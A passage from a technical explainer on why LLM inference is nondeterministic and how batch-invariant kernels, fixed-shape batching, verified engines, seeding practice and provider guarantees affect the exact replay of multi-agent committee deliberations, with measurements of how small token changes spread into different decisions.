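Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty explain the improvement by measuring how far a change of batch size shifts the gap between the two leading logits. For a small Qwen model, the shift at 99.9 percent of positions was at most 0.375 in BF16 and 0.000055 in FP32. Gaps smaller than 0.000055 are very rare, but a committee that writes enough text will eventually reach one.

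*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) calls LayerCast's reproducibility "statistical rather than by construction". NVIDIA's library still picks kernels that add numbers in different orders for an A100, an L40S and an H100, so the three GPUs compute different logits, though these usually lead to the same token. That may be good enough for comparing benchmark scores, but an engineer who needs exact replay has only a high probability of getting it.

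### Write fast, then check

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those from users who don't need repeatable answers. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request required a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch through the slower kernels, and output fell to 415. Gond and colleagues' own system, LLM-42, produced 911 with the same mix of requests.

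LLM-42 relies on the fact that most ordinary kernels change their order of addition only when the shape of the batch changes. If the engine always processes the same number of tokens together, each token's result is therefore bitwise identical wherever the token sits in the batch.

An engine reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). LLM-42 reads each prompt separately from other requests, so the first token of the answer is repeatable. It then writes later tokens at full speed in whatever batch is available and checks them afterwards.

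Suppose Agent 1's first token is "We" and fast decoding continues with "should", "repair", "it". LLM-42 then runs all four tokens through the model together, in a fixed-size window, to check which token should follow each one. If the check gives "should", "repair", "the", LLM-42 keeps the two matching tokens, replaces "it" with "the", and continues decoding from there. If all three match, it keeps them and adds the token that the check gives after "it".

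The user sees only checked tokens. LLM-42 also replaces the keys and values from the fast pass with those from the check, because a tiny difference in the cache could otherwise change a later token. Every check adds at least one token, so the process can't get stuck.

Checking longer windows takes less compute per token, but each mismatch discards more text. Extra decoding was about 7 percent with 32-token windows and 46 percent with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests at once, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

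Chu and colleagues made their measurements for MarginGate, a system that saves more by checking only the tokens with small margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite MarginGate's result on Llama-3.1-8B, where it restored identical texts by checking about 19 percent of decoding steps. Its threshold is calibrated for the model, so it could miss a disturbance larger than any in the calibration.

### Pad the batch to a fixed size

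Zhao and colleagues use the same property of ordinary kernels, which they call position invariance, but control the shape of the batch in advance. Let F_n be a kernel for batches of n requests, X a batch, and P any reordering of it. The kernel is position-invariant if

F_n(PX) = P F_n(X)

One requirement is that reordering the requests only reorders the results. Batch invariance is stricter because it also requires each result to be independent of the batch size, n.

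The CoRun system processes each prompt separately. During decoding, it always runs a batch of the same size, 256 in the main tests. If only 40 requests are active, CoRun fills the other 216 places with dummy tokens. Two operations need special treatment because their results can change with a request's position in the batch. CoRun doesn't split attention sums during decoding, and when several GPUs share a model, they combine their subtotals in a fixed order. Each request also keeps its own random-number state, so an agent that samples gets the same random draws even if its place in the batch changes.

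One decoding step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Across three large models and six workloads, CoRun produced 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But with only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch exceeded 64 places, because it was processing almost entirely dummy tokens.

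The direct test of CoRun's repeatability covered only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer, but it compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens exactly, which reveals smaller differences than comparing the text would. Zhao and colleagues also give a proof by induction. Processing a prompt by itself always produces the same starting state, and a batch of fixed size always turns the same state into the same next state. The proof assumes that every kernel used has the required property.

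### Which method suits which traffic?

LLM-42 adds little overhead when few requests need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues found it 33 percent faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on a set of chat conversations when 10 percent of requests needed repeatable answers. When all requests did, LLM-42 was 6 percent slower than SGLang's deterministic mode on the same conversations, but faster on the other seven workloads.

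Zhao and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for LLM-42, which performed worse than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request had to be deterministic. With 256 requests running at once and 64-token windows, an average of four requests need checking at every decoding step. The two teams used different baselines and loads, so both results may be right.

LLM-42 seems to work less well with mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues found that it discarded 45 percent of its fast tokens with one such model, compared with 24 percent for an ordinary model of similar size. They suggest this may be because rounding differences in the router can change which experts are chosen.

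The bridge committee's agents speak in turn, so a single deliberation sends only one request at a time. On a busy shared server, LLM-42 would avoid slowing down other users. Batch-invariant kernels would probably be better on a private machine, because CoRun would mostly process padding there. A researcher who runs the same deliberation hundreds of times in parallel could fill CoRun's batch and benefit from its speed.

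### Can training widen the margins?

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model so that fewer tokens are near-ties. They fine-tuned it, which means training it further, on the loss

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

L_CE is the usual training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the correct next token. z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the model's own top two candidates, m is the desired margin between them, and λ weights the penalty. With m = 1.5, a gap of 2 between the logits gives no penalty, while a gap of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 before weighting. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured disturbance.

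An earlier version applied the penalty to the gap between the correct token and the highest-scoring alternative. This made the problem worse because the correct token often wasn't the model's top-scoring one, so training raised its score towards the top score and created new near-ties.

They tested the final version on a half-billion-parameter model with a set of school mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced the number of changed tokens by 35 percent, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. Smaller values of m reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer changes.

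The remaining changes occurred at the same margins as before, with a median of 0.125, so a system like MarginGate would still need about the same threshold. The benefit also did not carry over from mathematics to programming. Because 38 percent of answers still changed, the method does not allow exact replay. It also produces new weights, so it can't help replay deliberations already run on the old model.

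### Why committees need more than batch invariance

A model can process the same text in two ways. When Agent 1 writes "The bridge needs repair", the model processes the sentence one token at a time. On Agent 2's turn, the engine processes the sentence's tokens together as part of the prompt. Both methods would give the same keys and values for each token in exact arithmetic, but on a real machine these may differ because the numbers may be added in a different order, as can also happen when the batch size changes.

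This matters because a token can take a different route in different runs, depending on what the cache holds. In round 2, Agent 1's prompt contains its own message from round 1. The server reuses the keys and values from when Agent 1 wrote that message if it still has them, but reads the message in bulk if it has deleted them to free memory. It also reads everything in bulk when someone resumes the deliberation at round 2 from a saved transcript, because the cache starts empty. In these cases, an exact replay requires both routes to give the same bits.

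The problem can also arise between agents. If two agents run on the same model and their prompts begin with the same text, Agent 2 may reuse keys and values that the server stored while Agent 1 was writing. The same problem arises when an auditor feeds a saved transcript through the model in a single pass to check whether the recorded tokens had the highest logits.

LLM-42 uses different orders of addition for reading and writing, so it doesn't share cached text between turns. Every turn therefore begins with a bulk read, in both the original run and the rerun. This takes extra computation. If each message has 100 tokens, the engine must process 800 tokens of transcript for Agent 3's last turn in the bridge committee. With a retained cache, it would process only the 200 tokens written since Agent 3 last spoke. CoRun's guarantee covers differences in other requests, batch position and order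 of arrival, but not in what the cache holds.

### A definition that covers the whole engine

The definition of deterministic inference by Qin and colleagues, which asks for identical logits whenever the prompt and the sampler state are the same, doesn't mention batches or caches at all. To put it in symbols, let C be the fixed configuration of model and platform. For a request r in an execution T of the engine, view(r, T) is the list of outputs that the user could observe:

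view(r, T) = ((ℓ₁, y₁), (ℓ₂, y₂), …)

Here ℓ₁ stands for the full set of logits at the first output position, bit for bit, and y₁ for the token chosen there. Write a ≤ b if list a is identical to the beginning of list b. The engine is deterministic if, for any two executions T₁ and T₂ under C and any newly admitted requests r₁ and r₂ in them with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

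view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁)

The definition compares two runs only up to the length of the shorter one, because one may stop early. If one run has produced three tokens and the other five, the first three tokens and their logits must be identical. The output must not depend on what the server does during a run, such as changing the batch, deleting part of the cache or reading the prompt in pieces.

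The definition says nothing about quality. An engine that always returned logits of zero and the same token would satisfy it.

### Testing the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Qin and colleagues tested both engines on one H200 GPU in BF16. They varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the engine read a long prompt, whether the engine wrote the text or read it in bulk, and whether it reused cached text. For each model, they made 784 comparisons of all the logits for the next token, and counted a comparison as a mismatch if even one bit differed.

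On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched every time with both attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. SGLang's deterministic mode matched every time with FlashAttention 3. With Triton, it passed every test of batches and prompt pieces, but the results of bulk reading matched those of writing in only 3 of 384 comparisons, because the two phases use different algorithms. Testing only batches would have made this setting look safe for a committee.

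On Gemma3-4B, all four settings produced mismatches in every category. The table gives the number of matches.

| Engine and mode | Attention kernels | Batch (of 296) | Prompt pieces (of 90) | Writing vs. bulk reading (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
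| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Part of the explanation is that some of Gemma's attention layers cover only a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it must enforce this window, and the result also affects its tile sizes. A long request from another user can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one.

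The test was deliberately severe. It used prompts of random tokens, with lengths close to the points where engines tend to change their behaviour, and it counted differing logits, most of which would not change a word of the output. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, because batch invariance doesn't guarantee identical bits for every route. Still, turning on the engine's deterministic mode doesn't guarantee that a committee running on Gemma3-4B can be replayed exactly.

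### What Vosti proves

Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, to satisfy the definition. It chooses its kernels once, at startup, and doesn't change them with the load. It reuses cached text only if all the tokens up to that point are identical.

The proof's central condition is that every cache entry equals, bit for bit, what the engine would compute for the same text with an empty cache. If this holds before a step, the new logits and cache entries also equal those from an empty cache, so the condition holds for the next step and, by induction, for the whole answer. Software checks the proof in two parts, one for the engine and one for the GPU kernels. The engine and the code that runs the models have about 14,000 lines, and their proof has about 65,000.

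In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but processed prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang. In a simulated workload of four long six-turn sessions, which resembles a committee's work more than single questions do, Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes.

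The proof assumes the correctness of the compiler that turns kernel code into GPU instructions, the GPU itself, and the translation between the two parts of the proof. It also assumes that certain values in the attention computation are finite, which Vosti doesn't check as it runs. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so neither the proof nor the tests apply to many of the largest models.

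### Other hardware, other software and hosted services

All of these bitwise guarantees hold only for a fixed configuration. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover other GPU architectures, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model among GPUs. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the batch shape, treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment with its own guarantee, and counts two A6000 cards working together as a different deployment from a single card.

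*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs produced identical bits when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format, kernel variant and division of work among GPUs. Even then, outputs varied for some models with weights compressed to integers, which the paper explains can happen when atomic adds race. An engineer should therefore test a compressed model before relying on it for replay.

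Large models usually run on several GPUs, which must combine their partial sums. *Detent* (2026) extends batch invariance to vLLM and SGLang on several GPUs by making the choice of kernel independent of the batch. Its title describes it as running at "near-stock speed". For different numbers of GPUs to produce the same bits, the additions must follow the same tree regardless of how many GPUs share them. Zhao and colleagues describe existing kernels that do this, called tree-based invariant kernels.

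*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, which is designed to give the same results on different types of GPU. Its linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication, produced identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs for every matrix shape tested, whereas LayerCast achieved only near-agreement. An identical transcript also requires attention, normalisation and every other operation to match across GPUs.

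These advances are of little use to a committee that runs on a hosted service unless the provider adopts them. LLM-42 lets a user mark a single request as deterministic, but the provider can still move to new GPUs or update its software. With open weights, a committee's operator can save the model and the software. An auditor replaying the deliberation years later will still need the same type of GPU, or kernels that produce the same bits on whatever has replaced it.

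## What else varies between two runs of the same committee?

Identical logits produce an identical transcript only if the rest of the run also repeats. If the agents sample their tokens, they must use the same random numbers at the same points. They must also read the same messages in the same order and get the same results from their tools, and any hosted model must not have changed between runs.

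### A seed fixes the draw but not the probabilities

To sample a token, the software lays the candidates' probabilities end to end, so that together they cover the range from 0 to 1. It draws a random number u from this range and takes the token whose stretch contains u. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, that is the first token k for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k > u

The sampler state fixes u, but rounding can still move the boundaries between tokens.

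Yuan and colleagues found a near-tie between "know" and "have" that can illustrate this, although their two runs used greedy decoding. "Know" had a probability of 49.75 percent in one run and 46.64 percent in the other. If the software lists "know" first and "have" second, "know" covers draws from 0 to 0.4975 in the first run but only up to 0.4664 in the second. A draw of 0.48 therefore picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. About 3 percent of draws fall between the two boundaries.

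If the software sorted the candidates by probability first, the share of draws that give a different token in the second run would rise to about 90 percent. "Have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in that run, so it would move to the front and cover the draws up to 0.4665. A draw of 0.30 would then pick "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Listing the tokens in a fixed order avoids this.

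A seed alone can't guarantee the same text on a busy server. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on a user's behalf, notes that seeded sampling in vLLM is not bit-reproducible when the engine batches requests.

Sampling usually makes two runs diverge sooner than rounding alone does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents. With DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs with another model, the first 93 tokens were identical. One agent then decided to search the code for a class, and the other to check the source with its shell tool.

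### One extra draw shifts all the later ones

Suppose the three agents of the bridge committee share one random-number generator and use one number per token. The generator produces 0.30, 0.80, 0.48, 0.95 and 0.10. In the original run, Agent 1 writes two tokens with the first two numbers, and Agent 2 uses 0.48 for its first token. If Agent 2's probabilities for "repair", "replace" and "close" are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent, it writes "repair".

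In the rerun, Agent 1's connection fails after one token and the software retries. The failed attempt has used up 0.30, so the retry uses 0.80 and 0.48, and Agent 2 starts with 0.95. Agent 2 now writes "close", even if its probabilities are exactly the same as before. One extra token in Agent 1's message would have shifted the draws in the same way.

The software can give every turn its own random stream by computing a new seed from a master seed, the agent's number and the round. Agent 2 then starts its turn with the same random number however many draws Agent 1 uses. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study of a six-player game, where the seed for each model call is derived from the game, the player's seat and the round. A retry gets a new seed, so anyone repeating such a run must also know which attempt produced each message. Even with separate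 streams, if a retry changes what Agent 1 says, Agent 2 reads a different transcript and its output probabilities change.

When agents run in parallel and share a random number generator, which numbers each agent gets depends on their relative speed. Switching from parallel to serial execution can also reassign the numbers. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a fallback program that handled problems serially and used different random numbers from the baseline despite having the same seed. Restoring a separate seed for each problem fixed the comparison.

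Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, recommend separate random number generators for a procedure's own random choices, for simulated data, and for scheduling and retries. In a committee, these would correspond to choosing tokens, simulating tools, and deciding how long to wait before retrying a failed call. With separate generators, a slow network can't change which token an agent draws. They also point out that resuming an interrupted run requires the generator's state at the interruption, which the initial seed doesn't provide.

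### When a snapshot leaves out the generator

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured the effect of this omission. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed rule so that only the environment could vary. The tool failures came from a random number generator shared by the whole program, and the saved states did not include the generator's position.

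Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each snapshot in a new process with the original seed and compared it with the live run. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations diverged. At a failure rate of 20 percent, 20 diverged. Unrelated random numbers would have caused about as many divergences. When they also saved and restored the random number generator's position, all 24 continuations matched the live run.

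Two simpler checks would have missed the fault. Comparing five copies restored from the same snapshot showed no differences, because they all started from the same wrong position. Checking the final grade wouldn't have revealed it either, since the grade never changed. The experiment used no language model, so it can't show how often such differences would change an agent's behaviour.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the random seed set once at the start, 42 replays matched the recorded output, database changes and verdict. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. All the improvement came from runs with repeated logins, where matches rose from 1 to 27 of 30. AppWorld randomly chooses when each login credential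 expires, and most mismatches were in the text that reported this time.

Most of these mismatches had no effect on the final database or the verdict when the recorded code ran to the end. A live agent might still react to the different text, so an engineer can't ignore the mismatches.

Resetting to the same seed at every step can make things identical that would otherwise differ. In one run with 20 logins, replays with and without resets both matched the recorded output and the final database. But the replay with resets issued the same credential every time, while the other issued 20 different ones. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest credential and tried to use the first one again, which worked after only one of the two replays. If a committee used one seed for every turn, two agents with the same model and prompt could likewise produce the same message, which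 defeats the purpose of having both.

### Message order, tools and clocks

The table lists other differences that the bridge committee could meet, and what its operator can do about each.

| What varies | Example | What the operator can log or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Message order | Agents 1 and 3 write at the same time, and Agent 2 reads them in order of arrival. | Log the order, or wait for both and always put Agent 1 first. |
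| Timeouts and retries | The price database answers too late, so Agent 2 argues without a figure. | Log every attempt and how it ended. Fixing the time limit doesn't fix the network delay. |
| Web pages and databases | The cost of repair is now 4.3 million instead of 4 million. | Save the original answer, or query a frozen copy of the database. |
| Clocks | Agent 1's prompt contains today's date, which changes its estimate of the bridge's age. | Log the time and set a simulated clock to it. |
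| Hosted model | The provider updates the model or its software without telling anyone. | Log the model version and request a fixed one. Only a private copy of the weights and software rules out a change. |

The game run by Huynh and colleagues removes the effect of message order. All six players in a round receive the same history and answer separately. The software then lists their moves by seat, whatever order the replies arrived in, but every round takes as long as the slowest reply. A committee whose agents respond to each other immediately can't work this way, so its operator would have to record the arrival order and enforce it in the rerun.

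Tool output can vary even on a private machine. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reran 94 recorded trajectories of coding agents, and 70 replayed exactly. In the other 24, the first mismatch came at a median of step 17 and was almost always in printed output, not in the files. Commands had printed random tokens, automatically generated names, or lists in no fixed order. The study dropped these trajectories instead of editing the output, because any continuation would have belonged to a different history.

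An operator can control much of this and still not get the same transcript. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, stores a fingerprint of each run's tools, its seed and the schedule on which its simulated world changes, and compares only runs whose fingerprints match. A rerun takes place in the same world, but the hosted models still sample differently, so the study bases its claims on sets of runs.

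### Ten games at temperature zero

Huynh and colleagues study a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund hasn't reached 120 units by the end, a catastrophe may wipe out the players' remaining money. In the games relevant here, the same model plays all six players. The model has no tools, and message order can't vary.

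Setting the temperature to zero removed surprisingly little of the variety between games. The ten games in each condition produced an average of 5.5 distinct records at temperature zero and 6.6 at 0.7. Two games counted as the same only if all six players made the same ten moves.

The comparison covers only moves, so it misses differences in wording that didn't change any payment. The average also hides differences between the five models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 2 in every round in nearly all of its games, so its records must have varied very little. If its ten games at temperature zero were identical, the other four models averaged about 6.6 distinct records.

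In the study by Huynh and colleagues, the seed has no effect at temperature zero, and every game in a condition starts from the same prompts. The first difference between two games therefore almost certainly came from the model service. Rounding that depends on the batch is a plausible cause, but the researchers can't separate it from other changes on the provider's side. Average payments were nearly the same at both temperatures. Huynh and colleagues conclude that replaying a condition gives "a new sample of the same design".

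### A replay that stayed separate

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) studied networks of agents that exchange messages and repeatedly agree or disagree with a statement. One run with 64 agents, planned for 12 rounds, stopped in round 5 when a request to the locally hosted Gemma model returned no answer.

Itkin restarted the whole run with the same model, prompts, sampling settings and seed for each agent and round. The replay differed from the rounds that the original run had already completed. Itkin attributes the difference to the GPU, which may not produce bitwise identical output even when the seeds match, but did not test this explanation against others.

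Itkin stored the replay as a complete, separate run and kept the failed original too. Agents in the later rounds of the replay were responding to messages that had never appeared in the original, so combining the original's completed rounds with the rest of the replay would have produced a transcript of a deliberation that never took place.

In the same study, two other runs were replayed after technical failures. For one of them, which used a hosted model, Itkin raised the time limit for each request from 45 to 120 seconds and sent requests through a single worker, so the replay conditions differed slightly from the original ones. A run qualified for replay only if a request had returned no answer. Without this rule, a researcher could replay runs with inconvenient answers until a better result appeared.

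*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replay from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The bridge committee could run this way because its agents speak in turn, but doing the same with 64 agents would be slow.

### What do model providers promise?

Providers mostly describe seeds as best-effort. According to OpenAI's documentation, outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the request settings and a value called the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint identifies the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Comparing fingerprints between runs can reveal such a change, but the text can still differ when they match.

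Even if 99 percent of calls repeated exactly, two runs of a committee of five agents that talk for 20 rounds would match on all 100 calls only about 37 percent of the time.

Even this limited promise may be withdrawn. According to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a discussion among users on OpenAI's forum, the seed setting is deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface and absent from the newer Responses interface. OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects on its *Create chat completion* page. Some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting either, as *Causal Agent Replay* points out, so an operator may be unable to request greedy decoding.

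Microsoft offers seeds for the models on its Azure service as a preview feature, again without a guarantee, and warns that requests allowing longer answers are generally less repeatable. Anthropic states that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Cohere goes further and says in its documentation that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, but it doesn't promise long-term reproducibility, because updates to the model may invalidate the seed. This could be enough for debugging soon after a run, but not for an audit a year later.

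Many providers offer model names that include a date, which should prevent an unnoticed switch to a newer model. Three of the five model names in the study by Huynh and colleagues include one. However, a name gives little information about the software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Release notes* (2026) that text from three Claude models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written. For one of these models, the watermark may be missing if the user changes the temperature or similar settings, which suggests that it affects how the service chooses tokens. If so, the same model name, prompt and settings could give different text before and after the watermark was introduced.

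Itkin recorded a digest, a checksum computed from the model's contents, for each local model, so anyone can check that they have the same model. For the hosted models, Itkin could record only the names the services returned, and notes that what ran behind those names could have changed. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, addresses this uncertainty by running the compared methods on the same day, requesting fixed versions where providers offer them, and repeating the experiment with an open-weight model.

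## Why can one changed word alter what a committee decides?

The longer a deliberation is, the more likely it is that some word will differ between two runs. Whether that difference changes the vote depends on how the agents respond to each other.

### Length alone

Suppose a small disturbance, such as a different batch size, changes the chosen token at one position in every 2,000 on average. That is about a tenth of the rate that Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. If every token carries the same independent risk p, a text of n tokens stays identical with probability

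P(identical) = (1 − p)^n

If each token has a probability p = 1/2,000 of changing on a rerun, a 600-token answer stays identical 74 percent of the time. Five agents that speak for 20 rounds at 200 tokens a message write 20,000 tokens, and their transcript stays identical about once in 22,000 reruns. A 20,000-token report by a single model would be equally unlikely to stay identical, because the odds depend on the length of the text and not on the number of agents.

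In practice, token changes are not independent, partly because some texts contain more near-ties than others. If half of all deliberations contained no near-ties and the other half contained twice the usual number, the average would still be one change per 2,000 tokens, but half of the deliberations would replay exactly. Changes within a run also all depend on batch sizes, so if the rerun gets the same batch sizes as the original, no tokens change. The formula is therefore better for showing how quickly the chance of exact replay falls with length than for predicting how often a particular committee's deliberations will replay exactly.

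It also stops at the first changed token, so it can't distinguish a transcript that differs by one adjective from one that ends in a different recommendation.

### How a word travels through the transcript

Suppose Agent 1 writes in round 1 of the bridge deliberation that a repair would last "about 20 years". If a near-tie between two words resolves differently and the text becomes "roughly 20 years", the change will probably have no effect. If it becomes "only 20 years", Agent 3, which favours replacement, may quote the phrase. Agent 2 then reads two messages that describe 20 years as a short time, and votes for replacement. The votes are now A, B, B instead of A, A, B, although no fact about the bridge has changed.

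*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) measured what agents take from each other's messages. Three copies of the same model answered a question independently, then read each other's answers and reasoning and answered again. In one experiment, an agent saw only the final answers of the agents that disagreed with it, or only their reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing the answers alone multiplied the odds that an agent would adopt the other side's answer by 1.8, and seeing the reasoning alone multiplied them by 3.7. The free text of a message, which a comparison of votes ignores, can therefore influence other agents more than the answer it states.

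An agent's answer has often changed before it writes any reasoning. When Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer immediately after reading the others, 49 to 65 percent of the eventual changes had already occurred, depending on the model. Among agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the figure was 13 to 35 percent. An auditor therefore can't rely on an agent's stated reasons to find the word that changed its vote.

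In the committees that Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim studied, a changed message appears in about 15 later prompts before it is dropped. By then, other agents may have repeated its point. Each prompt also includes a table of current positions, which can still show a changed preference after the message that led to it is gone.

### Twenty wordings of the same scenario

Shimao and colleagues tested rewordings on the committee they could replay exactly, which was five copies of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. They wrote 20 versions of each scenario, checked by hand that every version kept the original meaning, and did not change the agents' instructions, the parser or the voting rule. The committee's positions moved apart over the rounds.

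Fragility measures the effect on decisions as one minus the share of versions that lead to the most common recommendation. A fragility of 0.60 means that only 8 of the 20 versions led to the most common recommendation. With three options, at least 7 versions must agree, so fragility can't exceed 0.65.

Discussion causes only some of this variation. Single models are also sensitive to wording, so a committee that voted immediately, without exchanging any messages, would still answer some versions differently. The variation that discussion adds should make the differences grow from one round to the next.

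### Measuring how fast the runs separate

To measure this growth, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences over the three options in each round. Let x_i(t) be this average in round t of run i. With n runs, the mean distance between pairs of runs is

D(t) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} ‖x_i(t) − x_j(t)‖

Suppose three versions of the bridge briefing lead to average preferences of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), (0.48, 0.32, 0.20) and (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) for repair, replacement and closure in round 3. The straight-line distances between the three pairs are 0.028, 0.028 and 0.057, so D(3) is about 0.038.

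They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20:

ln D(t) ≈ a + λt

The slope λ is the divergence index. If λ is positive, the runs separate, and D grows by a factor of e^(17λ) over the 17 rounds.

They also applied the index to committees on commercial services, comparing repeated runs of the same text at temperature zero. On one health-policy scenario, the slopes ranged from 0.0221, at which D doubles about every 31 rounds, to 0.0947, at which it doubles about every 7. In the bridge example, D would rise from 0.038 to 0.055 at the lowest slope and to 0.19 at the highest. The larger distance is enough to turn a 50 to 30 percent lead for repair into a 43 to 37 percent lead for replacement.

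A positive slope can arise even if the agents don't amplify small differences. On a commercial service, rounding and batching can introduce new differences at every turn. If these added up like the steps of a random walk, D would grow with the square root of the round number. Fitting the same line to a square-root curve from round 3 to round 20 gives a slope of about 0.05. The lowest measured slope is less than half of that, so accumulation alone could account for it. The highest is almost twice 0.05, which is harder to explain without amplification.

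The experiment with 20 wordings avoids this problem because its computation is deterministic, but every agent receives the scenario again in every round. The altered wording therefore acts on the committee 100 times rather than once, and some of the growing distance may come from this repetition. Shimao and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity to nearby initial conditions, which slightly overstates it because the difference stays in the prompt throughout.

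### Roles, mixed models and shorter memory

A committee of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini without assigned roles had the lowest slope. Giving the agents roles (Chair, Welfare, Rights, Equity and Security) made the reruns separate faster, as did replacing the copies with a mixture of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The mixture produced the highest slope when the agents had no roles.

The two effects were not additive. A mixed committee with roles was more stable than one without them. Shimao and colleagues ran about 20 deliberations per combination, all on one scenario, which is too little evidence to conclude that roles stabilise mixed committees in general.

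Removing the Chair's mandate lowered the slope more than removing any other role's. The estimated effect had the same sign in all five scenarios and was clearest in immigration and health. If the other agents treat the Chair's messages as a summary of the discussion, a change in one of those messages would reach the whole committee and carry some authority.

The memory experiments are the best evidence for feedback through the transcript. Cutting the window from 15 earlier arguments to 3 slowed the divergence in four scenarios. Cutting it to a single argument also slowed the divergence in the immigration and climate scenarios, for which this test was reported. The length of the deliberation can't explain the improvement, because a committee with a short memory still sends just as many messages. However, a shorter window also prevents agents from answering arguments that have dropped out of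 it.

### One push inside the model

In their follow-up experiment, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai used a cleaner disturbance, altering the model's internal state only once, at a chosen token, and then letting greedy decoding continue.

The internal state is a long list of numbers that the model carries at each position. The researchers added a push to this list in one of the last layers and set the push's size relative to the list's magnitude. In each of five agent turns, they selected four positions from the first ten tokens: two with a small token margin, one with a median margin and one with a large margin. They counted a branch if the text differed anywhere in the ten tokens after the push.

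Low-margin positions branched in 604 of 5,120 trials and high-margin positions in 0 of 2,560. These totals include control trials with no push at all. Subtracting the published subtotals gives the effect of each size:

| Size of push, relative to the internal state | Branches at low-margin positions | Branches at high-margin positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4 percent) | 0 of 1,600 |
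| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20 percent) | 0 of 320 |
| 1.0 | 334 of 640 (52 percent) | 0 of 320 |

More than half of the branches came from a push as large as the internal state, which is far larger than a rounding error. But the low-margin positions also branched under smaller pushes, while the high-margin ones did not branch even under the largest.

The direction of the push mattered too. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai computed which direction would narrow the gap between the two leading tokens. Pushing that way caused a branch in 43 percent of trials, compared with 2.5 percent for the opposite direction. We would expect this if branches occur when a small change reverses the order of two nearly tied tokens.

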